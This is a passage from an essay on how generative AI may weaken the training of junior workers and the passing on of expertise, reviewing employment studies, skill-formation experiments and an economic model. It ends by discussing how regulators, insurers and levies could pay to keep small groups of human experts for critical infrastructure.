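The main challenge comes from *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026). Using government data on industries, Meng and Chen found that by late 2025 young people's employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16% relative to older workers and to other industries. But the same calculation gives falls of between 15% and 18% for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths. No employer had generative AI then, so this pattern alone cannot show that AI is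 the cause. Older workers in the same industries also lost jobs in the earlier episodes, but this time they apparently did not. The recent fall is also unusually large for a period without a downturn.

Studies of other countries and of particular tools have had mixed results. Meng and Chen cite Danish research that found no fall in early-career employment linked to adopting AI, and American research that linked the coding assistant Copilot to more hiring of entry-level software engineers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a British study in which firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, particularly of juniors.

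On balance, it seems harder for young people to get into jobs exposed to AI in the United States, but nobody knows how much of this is due to AI. The cause matters less to an institution that needs successors, because it will be short of experts either way. None of these studies looks separately at the companies that run power grids or water systems, so those companies need to count their own trainees.

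### What beginners learn alongside AI

Beginners who do get hired may learn either less or more than their predecessors did. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews experiments that tested people without AI after they had practised with it. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students, an ordinary chatbot raised marks on mathematics practice by 48% but lowered marks on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints raised practice marks by 127%, with no detectable loss on the exam. In a smaller trial by Contractor and Reyes, people who had studied with AI later outperformed those who had not, when neither group could use it. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is weakening skills across the population, because the largest datasets record what people do with AI and not what they can do without it.

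An experiment by Autor and colleagues is closer to ordinary work. Some practising patent lawyers used AI and others did not, and after three months they all did a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used AI outperformed those who had not. Juniors who had used it showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or badly. This suggests that some juniors learned from the AI while others let it do the work.

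Yao (2026), who describes that experiment in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, looked for a similar split among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete. Yao could not see who used AI, so the study relies on signs of it in practice records: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem, and fewer quick retries after a failure. Yao also identified users who had reached the finals of two contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person.

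Among the other users, those with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. Users one standard deviation higher on this measure gained about 18 fewer rating points, compared with an average gain of 300. The link was about twice as strong among people who started competing after Copilot's release, and close to zero among those who started before 2019. There was no clear link among the finalists. In one of the contests, recent entrants whose practice had shifted further towards the AI style tended to score higher without AI.

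Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds let through people who use AI to practise harder and exclude those who use it to avoid practising. This is plausible, but the evidence is fairly weak. The result for finalists depends on which inactive users Yao leaves out, and the higher scores in the contest come from only 67 recent entrants. Recent entrants' first-attempt success also differed most from their predecessors' on fairly hard problems and not at all on the easiest, which is strange if AI was responsible. Still, an employer can take from this that a good record of AI-assisted work is weak evidence that a trainee is learning. A test without AI would be better evidence, and trainees who know it is coming may practise differently.

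AI can also use up the time of the people who teach. In Google Summer of Code, newcomers receive stipends to work on open-source software under volunteer mentors, and some later become mentors. For *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) read the mentors' private mailing list and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators.

Applications and first contributions used to show mentors what a newcomer could do. One mentor chose an applicant because the proposal looked right, then found the applicant did not know how to use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and got an AI-generated answer. Mentors said they now spend more time checking work and enforcing rules about AI, and less time teaching. One organisation left the programme because it could not keep up.

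Some mentors also found AI useful, for instance to give contributors quick feedback before a person reviewed their code. Xing and colleagues did not interview the newcomers, who might describe things differently. The mentors found it almost impossible to tell whether AI had written a piece of code. Their experience suggests that mentors should instead ask contributors to explain the code, which is also a way of teaching them.

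### A model of knowledge passing between generations

Ide's economic model shows how automation could raise output now and lower it later, even if every beginner still has a job. It works like this:

1. Everyone works for two periods, as a novice and then as an expert.
2. An expert runs one project, which consists of a fixed amount of routine work. Machines do some of it and novices do the rest.
3. Each novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert they worked for.
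4. Novices want to work for the best experts and will accept less pay to do so, but they cannot pay for the privilege, so the lowest possible wage is zero.

Each working expert needs more than one novice, but there are only as many novices as experts, so the weakest experts get none and their methods disappear when they retire. The best experts each pass their skill to several people, so the next generation is better.

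Suppose each working expert has n novices, and AI then takes over work that Δ of them used to do. After t periods, output compared with what it would have been without the change is

(m/h)^Δ × (1 − Δ/n)^(θ−1) × (1 − Δ/n)^(θt)

Here m/h is how many times more productive a machine is than a novice, and θ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the best experts stand above the rest. From left to right, the formula multiplies a gain from better machines, a gain from weaker experts who can now find novices and start producing, and a loss that grows every period. The loss arises because more novices now learn from those weaker experts.

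Ide illustrates the model with n = 1.7, Δ = 0.5, m/h = 2 and θ = 0.5, which give these results:

| Periods after the change | Output compared with no change |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68% higher |
| 1 | 41% higher |
| 2 | 19% higher |
| 3 | about the same |
| 4 | 16% lower |

Ide's discount rate implies that a period lasts about ten years, so the gain would take roughly thirty years to disappear. These numbers are an illustration of the model, not a forecast. They still show why counting junior jobs is not enough, because the gain disappears in this example even though nobody loses a junior job.

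The slowdown depends mainly on the assumption that an expert can run only one project. If automation saved experts enough time to run several, the best of them might take on more novices in total, and growth would speed up. Ide thinks the early evidence fits a slowdown better, but concedes that nobody has yet tracked where displaced juniors go. In Google Summer of Code, some mentors seem to have less time for newcomers than before.

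The assumption that novices can offer only their labour in return for training explains why the market doesn't correct the problem. A novice who could borrow against future earnings might pay a leading expert for a place. But a lender can't repossess tacit knowledge, and automation makes the novice's labour worth less to the expert. So the expert automates the work instead of taking on a novice, even when the training would have been worth more to society than the savings.

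In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar reach a bleaker result by a different argument. In their model, people who work out their own problems also add a little to shared general knowledge. Very good AI advice makes that effort unnecessary, so people stop contributing, and general knowledge can eventually vanish. This happens only if people readily cut their effort when AI helps them and AI cannot replace what they would have contributed. If AI produces some new knowledge itself, the collapse is only partial.

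*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured how readily people cut their effort, and that AI may well produce general knowledge. The second objection looks strong in mathematics, where AI has proved conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, adds that the model has no overlapping generations, and argues that including them would change its main results. The MIT Stone Center derives a drastic policy from the model, a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. That policy would be hard to defend to anyone running a power grid, where worse advice can cause a blackout.

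### Whether human expertise is worth keeping

One could still argue that losing the experts might matter no more than losing clerks who could add long columns of figures in their heads, if AI can store what the experts know and supply it on demand, at lower cost and with fewer mistakes.

The claim about cost is mostly right for knowledge that people have written down. AI can search archives that no human staff could catalogue, and it traced the elliptic-curve seeds after people had failed to. The claim is less clearly right for tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on documented knowledge, and risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely on practice. This fits the idea that AI is weaker at tacit knowledge, though employers may have had other reasons. AI can also learn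 by doing when it can make many attempts and find out at once whether they worked, as in programming. A rare turbine fault gives it few chances to practise, and the people who repaired the last one may have recorded very little.

The claim about reliability is less convincing. A model does not retire, but its supplier can withdraw it, and an attack or a power failure can make it unavailable just when operators need it. An institution could remove some of this risk by keeping a copy on its own machines, but plants using the same model would still share its mistakes. If the model misunderstands a control system, it endangers every plant that relies on it, rather than the single plant an expert would endanger with the same misunderstanding.

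*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a much broader case against dependence, arguing that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces that work and cooperation, people could permanently lose their influence over these institutions, even if no AI system tried to seize power. For expertise, the worry is that once nobody understands a system, nobody can notice that it has gone wrong or decide to run it differently.

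There is some evidence that dependence makes errors harder to notice. Yao summarises experiments by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice made each person more accurate but everyone's answers more alike. People lost some of the knowledge that they had and the AI lacked, and groups working with AI did far worse than groups without it. But many errors can be noticed without an expert. Any customer can tell when the power is out, and a second AI system may catch other errors. The argument is therefore most convincing for systems whose results are hard to check, such as software that sets a grid's power reserves.

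An institution that keeps its experts may still be unable to change course, because managers can overrule them, as FAA managers did over the 737 MAX. But an institution with no experts has to take its supplier's word for what would happen if it switched the system off. Training new experts when the need arises can take years, as it does in weapons design at Los Alamos.

AI may shorten the time it takes to train successors. Yao cites Gaessler and Piezunka's study of chess players, in which training with a computer raised ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. If good AI teaching makes experts cheaper to train, it weakens the financial argument for doing without them.

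An institution therefore has good reason to keep a small group who can judge results that are hard to check, and who can restore service if waiting for outside help would do serious harm. It doesn't need to preserve everything its staff once knew. It can probably stop maintaining a skill if anyone can see whether the output is right and repairs can wait a month.

### Who could pay

A small group of experts can cost little compared with what it protects. If AI does all the work of the six trainees in the earlier example, and each costs $150,000 a year, the company spends $900,000 a year purely to train them. A utility with a million customers could cover this by charging each customer 90 cents a year, but a volunteer software project that the utility depends on could not raise the money that way.

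In a regulated industry, a licence condition is the most direct way to pay for expertise that is seldom used. Every competitor must bear the cost, so none gains by skipping it, and customers pay through their bills. The standard licence for British nuclear sites requires the operator to maintain adequate financial and human resources for safety, and to control any reorganisation that might affect safety. American reactor operators must keep requalifying, and airlines must pay for their pilots' simulator sessions. A company could meet a condition that specifies only a number of staff with people who have never run the system by hand, so the regulator should ask to see staff do it.

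Regulators need their own experts to judge such a demonstration, and they can charge the industry for the cost of employing them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget through fees. Staff paid for this way still get little practice, so a regulator might also arrange for them to spend time working at the plants.

Insurers have a reason to pay for expertise that prevents claims. Hartford Steam Boiler, an American company founded in 1866, has long inspected the boilers it insures. An insurer of machine-run systems could likewise charge less to a company whose staff had recently passed a surprise drill. But an insurer cares only about losses it would cover. A long regional blackout would cost far more than any policy pays out, and the public would bear the rest.

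When training benefits many employers, they can share the cost. Since 2017, Britain has helped fund apprenticeships through a 0.5% payroll levy on employers with annual pay bills above £3 million, so a company that hires trained people away from others contributes too. In the United States, Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, has helped hospitals pay for training doctors since 1965. Such schemes need to pay for the teachers' time as well as the learners'. Google Summer of Code attracts newcomers with stipends, but one organisation left because its volunteer mentors had no more time to give.

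A government could also keep a reserve of experts for emergencies. The Estonian Defence League, a volunteer force, has a cyber unit that draws on people who work in computing. The roster of COBOL veterans in 2020 was an informal version of this. Such reserves are cheap because their members practise, or once practised, in jobs that somebody else pays for. If AI takes over those jobs, the government will have to pay for the practice too, as the American weapons programme paid to maintain technicians' skills at an idle plant.
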